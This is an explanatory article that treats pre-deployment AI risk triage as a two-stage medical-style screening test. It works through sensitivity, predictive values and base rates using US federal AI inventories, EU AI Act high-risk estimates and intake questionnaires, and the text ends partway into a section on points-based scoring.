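# Pre-deployment AI risk triage as a two-stage screening test

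## How a two-stage screen works, and what its error rates mean

Pre-deployment AI risk triage is the practice of sorting proposed AI systems with a quick assessment, so that only some of them go through a full risk review before deployment. In companies and governments that do this, a team proposing an AI system fills in a short questionnaire or checks the idea against a list of risky uses, and the result determines how much scrutiny comes next. Practitioners usually call this first step intake or tiering. Medical screening programmes work the same way, using a cheap test to identify the people who should have a slower, better one. The questionnaire or list is the *intake screen*, the fuller examination is the *confirmatory review*, and a system sent from the first to the second is a *referral*.

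Organisations need the first step because they have so many AI uses to review. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the US federal total at 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before. Some of that growth probably reflects better record-keeping, as a Brookings Institution researcher told the news site FedScoop, but some agencies still have hundreds of uses each. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* lists 447 at the Department of Health and Human Services, 425 at NASA and 367 at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

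A full review takes too much expert time to apply to hundreds of proposals. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes the cases that reach its Sensitive Uses team, which examines high-impact applications, as fact-intensive and in need of bespoke guidance. The team includes engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists. When it reviewed a voice feature for the Copilot assistant, internal and external testers attacked both the underlying model and the product, the product team ran measurements on sets of conversations that human labellers read or listened to, and the reviewers then helped write the public documentation. Doing as much for a tool that tidies up meeting notes would waste effort and take the reviewers away from the voice feature. BCG's *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model* argues that when companies treat every request the same way, the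 low-risk ones use up attention that the high-risk ones need. BCG is a consultancy with an interest in selling governance advice, but the point is hard to dispute.

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases between July 2025 and June 2026. Employees answer a few factual questions about each case, and software then routes it to the requirements that apply. Over the same period, the Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases. These are cases in which foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or undermine human rights.

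The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool* separates the two stages more sharply. Australian government agencies have until 15 December 2026 to implement a requirement to assess the impact of in-scope AI uses, and the tool is one way to meet it. An official first completes four sections, one of which rates the inherent risks of the proposed use. If every rating is low, the assessment can stop there with an approving officer's agreement. If any rating is medium or high, the assessment continues through eight further sections. Incidental and lower-risk uses are excluded before the first stage, because the agency wrote the policy's scope to leave them out.

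Medicine has studied arrangements like these for much longer. The classic text is Wilson and Jungner's *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), a monograph for the World Health Organization. They adopt a definition of screening as a rapid and presumptive sorting of apparently well people, possibly by questionnaire. A positive result means only that the person must see a physician for diagnosis. They give screening two aims, to find disease while treatment can still help and to save the time of highly trained people. But they expected total medical work to rise, because screening finds more people who need treatment. An AI intake screen may well increase the total review work of an organisation that previously reviewed only the proposals it happened to worry about.

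### The two-by-two table

To say how well a screen works, we must first say what it is meant to find, which epidemiologists call the *target condition*. Here the target condition is being a "high-risk" AI system, meaning one whose risk warrants extra safeguards before deployment. To count the screen's errors, we also need a better judgement to compare its results with. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, notes that researchers used to call this the gold standard but increasingly prefer *reference standard*, because the supposedly definitive test has faults of its own. This caution applies even more to AI, which has no equivalent of a biopsy. The best available reference standard is the considered judgement of people who have examined the system properly.

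Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 intakes a year, of which 100 are truly high-risk. The *base rate*, the share of submitted systems that have the target condition, is then 10%. The organisation is choosing between two intake screens. Screen A is fairly discriminating, while Screen B refers a system on slight suspicion. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and a real base rate can be far from 10%. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, counted 215 of its uses as "high-impact" in 2025, according to Global Government Forum.

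| | Truly high-risk | Not high-risk | Total | Share truly high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen A: referred | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| Screen A: not referred | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% |
| Screen B: referred | 98 | 450 | 548 | 18% |
| Screen B: not referred | 2 | 450 | 452 | 0.4% |

Each screen has its own two-by-two table of true positives, false positives, false negatives (misses) and true negatives. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly high-risk systems that the screen flags. Screen A flags 80 of 100, a sensitivity of 0.80, and Screen B flags 98 of 100, or 0.98. *Specificity* is the share of systems not truly high-risk that the screen leaves unflagged. Screen A leaves 810 of 900 unflagged, a specificity of 0.90, and Screen B leaves 450 of 900, or 0.50.

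Those two measures are calculated down the columns, starting from a system's true risk status. A reviewer who receives a referral has to start from the screen's result and read along the row. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged systems that are truly high-risk: 80 of 170 (47%) for A and 98 of 548 (18%) for B. The *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged systems that are not high-risk, 97.6% for A and 99.6% for B.

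People confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value so often that Trevethan spends much of the article on the mistake. It is like reasoning that because dogs have four legs, an animal with four legs is probably a dog. An intake team told that its form is 98% sensitive may treat a referral as near-proof of high risk, even though more than four in five referrals under Screen B are false alarms.

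A and B could be the same questionnaire with two different *cut-offs*, the score or rule above which a system is referred. Wilson and Jungner illustrate the trade-off with 100 women, 20 of them anaemic. With a haemoglobin cut-off of 10 grams per 100 millilitres, the test finds 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2 healthy women. At 12 grams, it finds 19 and wrongly flags 10. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better test.

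The base rate matters as much as the test. With sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and base rate $p$,

$$PPV = \frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)}.$$

If only 20 of the 1,000 intakes were high-risk, the positive predictive value would drop from 47% to 14% for Screen A and from 18% to about 4% for Screen B, even with both questionnaires unchanged. *Disease Prevalence Matters* shows the same effect for a rapid coronavirus antigen test with a sensitivity of 69.2% and a specificity of 99.1%. Where 1% of people have the infection, 43.7% of positive results are correct. Where 0.1% have it, the figure is 7.1%, but giving a molecular test to those who tested positive raises it to 70.8%. A second stage is useful mainly because it tests a group in which the condition is already much more common.

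Error rates measured in one setting may not apply in another. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the usual view, that a test's sensitivity and specificity are generally stable while its predictive values change with the base rate. Trevethan, however, warns against treating any of these measures as fixed, since they also depend on the sample studied. That caution seems right for AI intake, because a questionnaire tuned on chatbots may do worse on software agents that can spend money.

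### The argument for the more sensitive screen

Screen B is more useful for ruling out high risk than for confirming it. It refers half of the harmless systems, so a referral is only weak evidence that a system is high-risk. Before screening, the odds that a system is high-risk are 1 to 9. A flag from Screen A multiplies those odds by 8 (0.80 divided by 0.10), and a flag from Screen B by just under 2 (0.98 divided by 0.50). Of the systems that A lets through, about one in 42 is high-risk, compared with one in 226 for B.

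The case for B is that confirmatory review can clear a false alarm, but a missed system gets no further review and enters use without the safeguards it needed. If the first stage only has to decide which systems get a proper look, it should miss very few that need safeguards and leave the second stage to sort out the false positives. Wilson and Jungner take this view of medical screening. They accept "a fairly high false-positive rate" but want very few false negatives, because a missed case can mean disaster for the individual and, with an infectious disease, undetected spread to others.

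Going from A to B finds 18 more high-risk systems but requires 378 more reviews. That is 21 reviews for each additional find, 20 of them on systems that turn out to be fine. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the resources a review takes and the consequences of a miss. Trevethan would accept many false positives where follow-up is cheap, quick and not stressful, but few where it is expensive or harmful. The reviews that Microsoft describes are neither cheap nor quick. But an experienced reviewer may need only a few minutes to see that the meeting-notes tool should not have been flagged, and if most of B's 450 false alarms are like that, B requires much less work than 548 full reviews.

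Most of the doubts about Screen B concern what happens after referral. It refers more than three times as many systems as Screen A. If the same few people must review them all, each case gets less attention, and reviewers may clear a high-risk system that the screen caught. Even unhurried reviewers will wrongly clear some, so an organisation using Screen B ends up identifying somewhat fewer than 98 high-risk systems. A false alarm also delays a project, and it may trigger further checks and duties that nobody gets round to lifting. Some correct labels prevent no harm, because the systems meet the definition of high-risk but would never have hurt anyone.

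The argument for B rests on its sensitivity, which in practice is the hardest of these quantities to measure. The figure of 0.98 is an assumption made for the example. An organisation that examines only its referrals never looks at the other 452 systems, so it cannot tell whether they include two misses, none or thirty.

### When a screening programme is worth having

A screening programme needs more than a good test to justify it. Wilson and Jungner set out ten principles for deciding whether to screen for a condition. The condition should be an important health problem with an understood natural history and a recognisable latent or early stage. The test should be suitable and acceptable to the population. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost should be in balance with medical spending as a whole, and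 case-finding should be a continuing process instead of a single campaign.

Most of this applies readily to AI. The early stage is the time between design and launch. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* uses this period by requiring Australian agencies to start the assessment at the design stage and finish it before deployment. The facilities for diagnosis are reviewers with enough time to review. Wilson and Jungner thought the ability to treat was perhaps the most important criterion. For AI, this means having a safeguard that would lower the risk and someone with the authority to insist on it. Labelling a system high-risk does not make it safer if the organisation then deploys it unchanged.

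They also say that screening can be pointless when nearly everyone has the condition. With parasitic worms in some places, for example, it can be cheaper to treat the whole population than to test it first. Similarly, a unit that builds only tools for deciding on benefits or parole might as well send every proposal to full review.

*Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age* (Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues) reviewed more than 50 lists of screening criteria from the forty years after Wilson and Jungner published their ten, and found that most overlapped with the original list. It also reports complaints that the criteria are too vague to apply consistently. Newer lists add requirements for informed choice, quality assurance and accountability. If applied to AI, the original ten would probably help reviewers ask the right questions but leave most of them unanswered.

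### Where the medical comparison is weak

The arithmetic of the two-by-two table holds for any yes-or-no classification, whether of patients or of software. Medicine's practical experience may not apply to AI systems, because they differ from patients in ways that affect the error rates.

The risk of an AI system depends largely on its use, whereas a tumour is in the patient whatever the patient does for a living. The same language model can summarise minutes in one office and rank applicants for housing in another, and only the second use is likely to need extra safeguards. Microsoft says the risk of agentic systems, which take actions through other software, depends increasingly on how people combine models with tools and which permissions they grant. A screen should therefore assess a particular proposed use with its particular connections. Assessing the model alone reveals little about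 the risk, and clearance for one use is poor evidence about the next.

The target condition can also appear after screening, and a sensitivity of 0.98 at launch does not cover risks that arise later. Diseases also develop over time, which is one reason for Wilson and Jungner's tenth principle, and medicine responds by repeating tests at intervals. But an AI system often becomes high-risk on an identifiable day, because somebody connected it to a new database or let it act without approval, so such events are better triggers for reassessment than calendar dates. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for tiering AI agents, suggests reassessment when a tool gets new integrations, a different deployment model or a different scope of data access. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to revalidate an assessment after any material change in scope, usage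 or operation. Both approaches depend on someone noticing and reporting the change.

The most awkward difference is who supplies the answers. A haemoglobin reading does not depend on what the patient hopes, whereas intake questionnaires usually go to the people who want the system approved. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) lists product owners, domain experts and general users who want a model to speed up their work as likely respondents to its questionnaire. The State of Indiana's *AI Use Case Questionnaire* (2026) goes to the person submitting the proposal, and one of its first required questions is whether the agency's executive leadership supports the idea. In Australia, the assessing officer may come from the business area that is about to deploy the system. The Western Australian Government sends a project to its AI Advisory Board if the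 risk remaining after mitigations is mid-range or higher, and the board receives the project's own self-assessment. Large or specially funded projects go to the board regardless of how the team rates its own risks.

A team can understate its project's risks without being dishonest. After months of work, it tends to see those risks as manageable, and it soon learns which answers lead to a long review. An intake form may be better compared to the medical exam that pilots must pass to keep flying, since pilots have a reason to leave things out. In the table, biased answers move high-risk systems from the referred row to the row that nobody reviews. A screen that reached 0.98 when disinterested researchers filled in the form could therefore do much worse with project teams, especially if referrals cause long delays that give teams a stronger incentive to avoid them.

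## Defining what counts as high-risk and estimating how common it is

The example with Screens A and B took as given that 100 in every 1,000 intakes were high-risk. A real organisation first has to define "high-risk", and its definition determines both the base rate and whether a particular referral is correct or a false alarm. The US government ran something close to an experiment on this when it changed its definition of risky AI between two annual inventories of agencies' AI uses.

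### The federal inventories of 2024 and 2025

In March 2024, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, required minimum safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. In April 2025, OMB replaced it with a memorandum that has a single category, "high-impact" AI. Friedler and Selbst (2025) conclude in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the two memoranda cover largely the same systems. Both include a *presumption list* of uses that agencies treat as high-risk unless they can show otherwise. The 2025 list drops election infrastructure and many education uses, such as detecting cheating and influencing admissions.

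OMB also changed how much the AI must matter to a decision for its rules to apply. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the 2024 rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the 2025 rules cover AI used as "the principal basis" for one. Software that ranks tips for an investigator influences which tip the investigator opens first, but an agency can argue that the ranking was not the principal basis for opening a case. *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes the definition as "a principal basis", which would allow a decision to have more than one. Agencies that use "the" may be applying a stricter test than OMB wrote.

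Agencies labelled 351 AI uses as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 and 445 as high-impact in 2025. The 2025 figure is 12.3% of that year's inventory. The 2024 share is 16.5% if the inventory held about 2,130 uses, as Brookings' figures imply, or 20% if it held the 1,757 that GovExec reports.

Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across 2024 and 2025 by agency and name. Of those with a risk label in 2024, 175 (85%) kept one in 2025 and 32 lost it. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, such as machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of all the downgrades by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses, including some in health care billing and diagnosis, gained a label for the first time.

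Suppose an intake form had flagged exactly the 207 matched uses that agencies labelled in 2024. It would agree perfectly with the 2024 labels, but measured against the 2025 labels it would have a sensitivity of 96% (175 of 183) and a positive predictive value of 85% (175 of 207), even though neither the form nor its answers had changed. The FBI tool would have changed from a true positive to a false positive, though it presumably did the same work in both years.

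The new definition explains only part of the fall in the percentage. Among the matched uses, the number of labels fell by 12%, from 207 to 183, whereas the share across the full inventory fell by a quarter. Much of the rest comes from the uses agencies added. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, only one of them high-impact. NASA attributed the jump to reporting more of its research and development, not to any major change in how it uses AI. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be 13.9%.

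OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also affects the denominator. It lets agencies report twenty common kinds of use collectively, such as scheduling meetings, drafting documents and generating code, so many low-risk uses never appear as separate entries. It also excludes most basic and applied research, national security systems and the Department of Defense. But agencies must list uses they retired during the year, which made up about 9% of the 2025 total. An intake team sees only new proposals, which may include repeated requests for common tools such as meeting transcribers, so its base rate could be well below the government's 12%.

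The share of AI uses labeled high-impact varies widely by agency. The Department of Veterans Affairs applied the label to 59% of its uses and NASA to 0.2%. Excluding Veterans Affairs, the government-wide share is only 7%. Part of this variation must reflect real differences in the agencies' work. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI remains in research because of its strict safety standards for human spaceflight. But the Department of Health and Human Services, which had the largest inventory, also reported a very small share. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum behind the new category, leaves each agency's chief AI officer to set up a process for deciding which uses are high-impact. The totals don't show how much of the variation comes from the systems and how much from those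 processes.

### European estimates, 2021 to 2026

European estimates vary even more. Most concern the European Union's AI Act, which puts strict requirements on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, education and law enforcement.

In the 2021 impact assessment for its proposal, the European Commission estimated that the requirements would affect "no more than 5% to 15%" of AI applications. The Commission needed a figure to scale down its estimate of compliance costs, and it based this one on the reasoning that high-risk uses would be exceptional, without counting any applications. It acknowledged in the same passage that legislators had yet to decide which applications would count as high-risk.

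appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) describes an attempt to classify real examples. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, took 106 systems from a public library and applied the drafts of the law. It judged 19 to be high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited. It could not decide on the other 42. The high-risk share was therefore somewhere between 18% and 58%, depending on how a regulator or court would resolve the unclear cases. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, compared with none of the 14 in marketing and sales, so a company that mainly builds recruitment tools has little use for an average across all functions.

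The unclear cases resulted mostly from a few undefined terms. The classifiers did not know, for instance, whether software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance is a "safety component" if it sits outside the machine, or whether recommending a task to a worker counts as allocating it. appliedAI wanted legislators to narrow the rules, so it had some reason to stress the uncertainty. It also reported that, in its discussions with EU institutions, most of the unclear cases looked likely to fall into the lower-risk class.

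*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) classified German products and projects under the Act's 2021 draft, with help from experts in computer science and law, and found that the Act would regulate about 30% of them. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) combines 535 systems from that study with appliedAI's earlier 106. Almost three in ten of the 641 are high-risk and about one in ten is unclear. If appliedAI's 42 unclear cases kept that label, only around 20 of the other 535 were unclear, or roughly 4%, compared with 40% of appliedAI's. The two collections differ, but the teams probably also differed in how much doubt they would tolerate before choosing a class.

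The newest large count, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), uses the final law. It classifies 142 of 559 German AI startups (25.4%) as high-risk, after excluding 69 that it could not classify. The institute contrasts this with the Commission's 5% to 15%, but the Commission was estimating a share of applications, whereas the institute gave each startup the class of its riskiest product. The 628 startups had 2,451 uses in total. If each high-risk startup had only one high-risk use, about 6% of uses would be high-risk, which is inside the Commission's range. The true share is probably higher, but it can't be calculated from the 25.4% figure. The classifiers also ignored a provision of the Act that exempts some listed uses from the high-risk class.

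Even the European definition of high-risk was still unsettled in mid-2026. The European Commission was taking comments on its draft guidelines until late June, according to *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating the risk on which the classes are supposedly based.

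### The two screens at other base rates

Plausible base rates range from under 1% to over 50%, so an organisation cannot assume that its own rate is the 10% used in the running example. If only 1% of the 1,000 intakes are high-risk, there are 10 to find. Screen A flags 8 of them along with 99 of the 990 harmless systems, so its positive predictive value is 8 in 107, or 7.5%. Screen B flags 9.8 of them on average, along with 495 harmless systems, for a positive predictive value of 1.9%.

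| Base rate | Screen A: referrals per 1,000 | Screen A: share truly high-risk | Screen B: referrals per 1,000 | Screen B: share truly high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 107 | 7.5% | 505 | 1.9% |
| 5% | 135 | 30% | 524 | 9.4% |
| 10% | 170 | 47% | 548 | 18% |
| 25% | 275 | 73% | 620 | 40% |
| 58% | 506 | 92% | 778 | 73% |

At a base rate of 10%, choosing B over A requires 21 extra reviews for each additional high-risk system found. At 1%, it requires about 221. Only about one in 450 of the systems that A lets through at 1% is high-risk, a lower proportion than B achieves at 10%. The argument for a very sensitive screen is therefore much weaker where high-risk systems are rare, unless a single miss would be catastrophic. The argument is much stronger at 58%, where nearly a quarter of the systems that A lets through are high-risk and most of B's referrals are correct.

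Screen B's workload is a poor guide to which of these situations an organisation is in. B refers 505 systems when 10 are high-risk and 548 when 100 are, because most of the systems it refers are harmless in both cases. A manager who sees half of all proposals going to review could easily conclude that the organisation does a lot of dangerous work.

### Why an official's label is not a reference standard

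The federal percentages are shares of uses that officials labelled, which makes them closer to a screen's referral rate than to a base rate. If $f$ is the share labelled, then $f = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$, and rearranging gives the base rate:

$$p = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

If officials made errors at the same rates as Screen A, the 12.3% they labelled in 2025 would imply a true base rate of 3.3%. If they instead missed 40% of high-risk uses and mislabelled 1% of the others, the true rate would be 19%. The inventories provide no way to choose between these estimates, because nobody has independently checked a sample of the labels.

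Officials also have reasons to avoid the high-impact label. Under OMB's rules, an agency that applies it to a deployed use must answer further questions about testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals, although many agencies leave some of them blank. FedScoop found that several agencies revised their inventories in April 2026, around the deadline for bringing high-impact uses into compliance, and in some cases removed the label. Some of those removals may have been honest corrections, and so may the decisions not to label 110 uses that agencies had first presumed to be high-impact, but an outsider cannot tell from the final label alone.

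The wording gives officials wide discretion. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that "principal basis" was an extremely narrow test. Friedler, who had worked on the earlier policy and so is hardly neutral, said that it "can be really hard to tell" whether a system meets it, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process. She is probably right for a pre-deployment screen, because a project team can tell at the design stage whether an output will reach the person making a decision, but not how heavily that person will rely on it once the system is in use.

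People who aren't trying to avoid the high-risk label also struggle to classify their systems. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a very large industrial company used a web tool based on the AI Act. The first 11 classified their own AI projects under observation. When asked about prohibited practices, several of them considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what they intended it to do, which often led to the wrong class. Of the 67 who later worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. The study didn't measure how many people reached the right answer, so it gives no error rate, but it suggests that a well-meaning team's label is weak evidence of the true class.

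Testing a new form against past official decisions has a more basic problem. If those decisions came from an older form, or from the same teams' accounts of their own projects, close agreement shows only that the new form reproduces the old judgement. If officials overlooked a high-risk use, the new form would be marked wrong for flagging it and right for missing it.

### Building a better standard

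A better reference standard requires experts to examine a sample of systems without knowing the screen's results. The sample must include systems that the screen did not flag. Simple random sampling will usually produce too few high-risk systems. At a base rate of 1%, 200 randomly chosen systems would include about two. An organisation can sample more heavily from the groups where it expects to find risk, then weight the results by each group's true share of all systems.

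For each sampled system, someone outside the project should compile a file on what the system does, whom it affects, which data and tools it can reach and what happens when it is wrong. The file should leave out the screen's score and the team's own rating. Two reviewers then read it separately and write down a class and their reasons before discussing it. Schnitzer and colleagues found that classification under the AI Act takes legal, technical and domain knowledge, so each reviewer may need to be a small team. Reviewers should be able to answer "unclear" and should say whether the cause is a missing fact, which more investigation can supply, or an ambiguous rule, which only the owner of the definition can clarify.

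The 2026 startup study shows why reviewers should not see the screen's result. Five language models voted on a class for each use, and two experienced people then checked the result independently of each other, but both started from the models' label. In the final comparison, the reviewers had moved 55 startups out of the high-risk class and none into it. If their labels are correct, the tool had a sensitivity of 142 out of 142. The tool may simply have labelled too many startups high-risk, as the appliedAI Institute for Europe concluded. But a reviewer who reads a fluent explanation of why something is low-risk has little reason to look for errors, and the same result would appear if both reviewers had missed some high-risk startups. The institute says it chose not to use stronger methods because it wanted an exploratory map, which is reasonable, but its figures are a poor basis for claims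 about how often such a tool misses high-risk cases.

Once both reviewers have finished, the organisation should measure how often they agreed, and raw agreement will flatter them when high-risk systems are uncommon. Suppose each reviewer calls 20 of 200 systems high-risk and they coincide on 12. They also agree that 172 are not high-risk, so they agree on 184 of 200, or 92%. Two people handing out 20 high-risk labels at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, corrects for such luck by dividing the agreement above chance by the most there could have been:

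$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56.$$

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Here the reviewers disagree on 16 of the 28 systems that at least one of them called high-risk. That is too much disagreement to measure the screen's sensitivity to two decimal places, as a figure of 0.98 would require.

A third reviewer or a discussion can settle disagreements, but the organisation should keep the original votes. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters judged which of the AI Act's requirements address risks specific to AI, and a vote weighted by confidence decided the outcome. At least one rater said yes for 44 requirements, but the vote confirmed only 27. The researchers still included the other 17 in the next step of their analysis. An organisation could similarly calculate an intake screen's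 sensitivity twice, first counting only the systems that both reviewers called high-risk and then counting those that either did. A large gap between the two results would mean that the organisation should improve its definition of high-risk before revising the questionnaire.

Reviewers can agree often and still be wrong, since two people trained on the same guidance can miss the same risks. Checking their judgments against later incidents is useful but slow, and many high-risk systems will never cause a recorded incident.

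### Easy cases, hard cases and measured accuracy

Even if the labels are correct, a screen's measured accuracy depends on which systems it is tested on, as Trevethan warned. Suppose Screen A catches 95% of obviously high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but only 50% of borderline ones, such as a scheduling tool that uses individual workers' records. If two thirds of the high-risk systems are obvious, its overall sensitivity is 0.80, the figure in the example. That would rise to about 0.91 in a test where 90% of them are obvious, and fall to 0.65 in a department where only a third are.

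Test sets tend to contain obvious cases, because the people who build them need cases with known answers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) uses six scenarios, including emotion recognition at work, candidate ranking, a customer service chatbot and a spam filter. These suited the study's purpose of testing how online checkers handle the different branches of the law. But most of them follow examples in the Act or in official material about it, and a checker that gets all six right may still fail on a less obvious case such as predictive maintenance. Removing unclear cases has a similar effect. The 2026 startup study reports 89.6% accuracy for its tool, but only on the 559 startups that people managed to classify.

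A screen's specificity also depends on which harmless systems go through it. Suppose 400 of the 900 harmless intakes in the running example are trivial tools that Screen A never flags, and the organisation exempts them from intake, much as OMB lets agencies report common uses collectively. The base rate rises from 10% to 17%. Screen A still flags the same 80 high-risk and 90 harmless systems, so its positive predictive value stays at 47%. Its specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.82, however, because the 90 false positives now come from 500 harmless systems instead of 900. Anyone comparing two organisations' screens by specificity alone could mistake a difference in exemption rules for a difference in quality.

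Published precision figures also depend on the base rate. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports that a language model system with access to the text of the Act reached a precision (positive predictive value) of 0.82 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.88 on high-risk scenarios. If a quarter of the test scenarios were high-risk, the system's false positive rate would be about 6%. With the same error rates, its precision would drop to about 60% in an organisation with a base rate of 10%, and to 12% in one with a base rate of 1%. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that real proposals are as easy to classify as the benchmark's scenarios.

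## Writing the intake questions and combining the answers

An intake screen's error rates depend on which questions it contains and which answers lead to a referral. Most organisations use one of three rules, or a mixture. Under an any-yes rule, a single worrying answer sends a system to review. Under a points rule, each answer adds to a score, and systems above a cut-off go to review. Under a presumption list, the team checks whether its proposed use appears on a list of sensitive uses, such as the EU's Annex III or the US list of presumed high-impact uses.

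### One "yes" is enough

The National AI Centre's *AI screening questions* is a good example of the any-yes rule. The centre is an Australian government body that advises organisations on adopting AI, and it intends the form as a quick check before anyone writes a business case. The seven questions ask whether the system:

1. handles personal, sensitive or confidential information
2. responds freely to end users without meaningful human oversight
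3. acts autonomously at scale, or would be hard to control
4. makes or supports decisions affecting vulnerable or marginalised people
5. operates in a regulated area or can have legal effects
6. could cause harm that is difficult to contest or reverse
7. serves many purposes or is easy to adapt beyond its intended use.

If every answer is "no", the team follows its organisation's normal procedure. If any answer is "yes", the centre recommends consulting senior leadership or a governance committee before detailed planning. The centre wants to keep less important uses from overwhelming governance processes.

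The questions about confidential data and adaptability work against that aim. The examples of confidential data include employee information and company material in a prompt, which covers a tool that summarises meetings, a coding assistant with access to private code and a program that drafts email replies. The examples of adaptable systems include anything based on a general-purpose language model, which would cover almost any assistant an office worker might ask for.

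Even the centre's own example of a less risky system, a chatbot that handles restaurant bookings, would probably get a "yes" because it has to record names and phone numbers. If it runs on a general-purpose language model, it also matches the examples for the questions about free responses and adaptability. A scripted bot wouldn't match those examples, but it would still have to record phone numbers.

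Suppose that 70% of the 900 harmless systems in the running example handle confidential information and 60% use a general-purpose model. If the two features are unrelated, these two questions alone flag 88% of the harmless systems, or 792. If every system with a general-purpose model also handles confidential information, they flag 630. Screen B, which was meant to be the over-cautious option, flags only 450. The other five questions cannot reduce the number flagged, because an extra question under an any-yes rule can only add referrals, so the specificity of the whole form is never higher than that of its least specific question.

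The National AI Centre does not require a full review after every "yes" to its *AI screening questions*. According to its web page, the questions have "no scores or automatic outcomes", and organisations may adapt the wording. A "yes" on confidential data could lead to a two-minute conversation. But an organisation that sent every "yes" to confirmatory review would review nearly everything. It would do better to send ordinary confidentiality questions to its existing privacy or security check, and to send a system to confirmatory review because of its data only when the system uses information about people to make or influence decisions about them.

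### How errors add up across questions

An any-yes form can flag too many systems even if each question is fairly specific. If the questions make their errors independently, the sensitivity and specificity of the whole form are

$$Se_{any} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - Se_i), \qquad Sp_{any} = \prod_i Sp_i.$$

Seven questions with a specificity of 0.9 each give an overall specificity of 0.48, which falls to 0.21 if each has a specificity of 0.8. Sensitivity rises when the questions are combined, so seven questions that each catch only half of the high-risk systems together catch 99% of them. Screen B could be a form of this kind, since seven independent questions that each caught 43% of high-risk systems and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless ones would have almost exactly its error rates.

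Independence is a strong assumption. It means that a harmless system that gets one "yes" is no more likely than other harmless systems to get another. In practice the answers cluster, as the booking chatbot shows. If all seven questions flagged the same harmless systems, overall specificity would stay at 0.9. If they all flagged the same high-risk systems, overall sensitivity would be only 0.5.

Most real forms probably lie in between. Suppose a fifth of the harmless systems are chatbots and similar tools, with a 40% chance of a "yes" on each question, while the rest have a 2.5% chance. Suppose also that a fifth of the high-risk systems are of a kind the form's writers didn't anticipate, with a 10% chance of a "yes" on each question, while the rest have a 60% chance. Each question still has an average specificity of 0.9 and an average sensitivity of 0.5, but the results for the form as a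 whole change considerably.

| Rule for referral | Sensitivity, independent answers | Specificity, independent answers | Sensitivity, clustered answers | Specificity, clustered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one "yes" | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| At least two | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| At least three | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

Under the any-yes rule, clustering reduces the number of systems falsely flagged, because the false alarms fall repeatedly on the same systems. But it also raises misses from about one to about ten in every 100 high-risk systems, and nearly all the missed systems are of the unforeseen kind. An eighth question similar to the first seven would catch few of them. A question written for the unforeseen kind could catch most of them, but someone would have to identify that kind before writing the question.

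Wrong answers also cluster because one employee usually answers all the questions. Someone who misunderstands the project, or wants to play down its risks, is likely to get several answers wrong in the same direction. An organisation therefore has to test the form as a whole instead of multiplying the error rates of single questions and concluding that the form's sensitivity is 0.99.

### Points scores and the Canadian assessment

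If the answers were independent, requiring two "yes" answers rather than one would cut referrals from 569 to 228 while still finding 94 of the 100 high-risk systems, down from 99. But a simple count gives every question the same weight. On the Australian form, the booking chatbot could get three "yes" answers, while software that controls the pressure in a gas network might get only two, for irreversible harm and for working in a regulated area. A cut-off of three would refer the chatbot but not the gas software.

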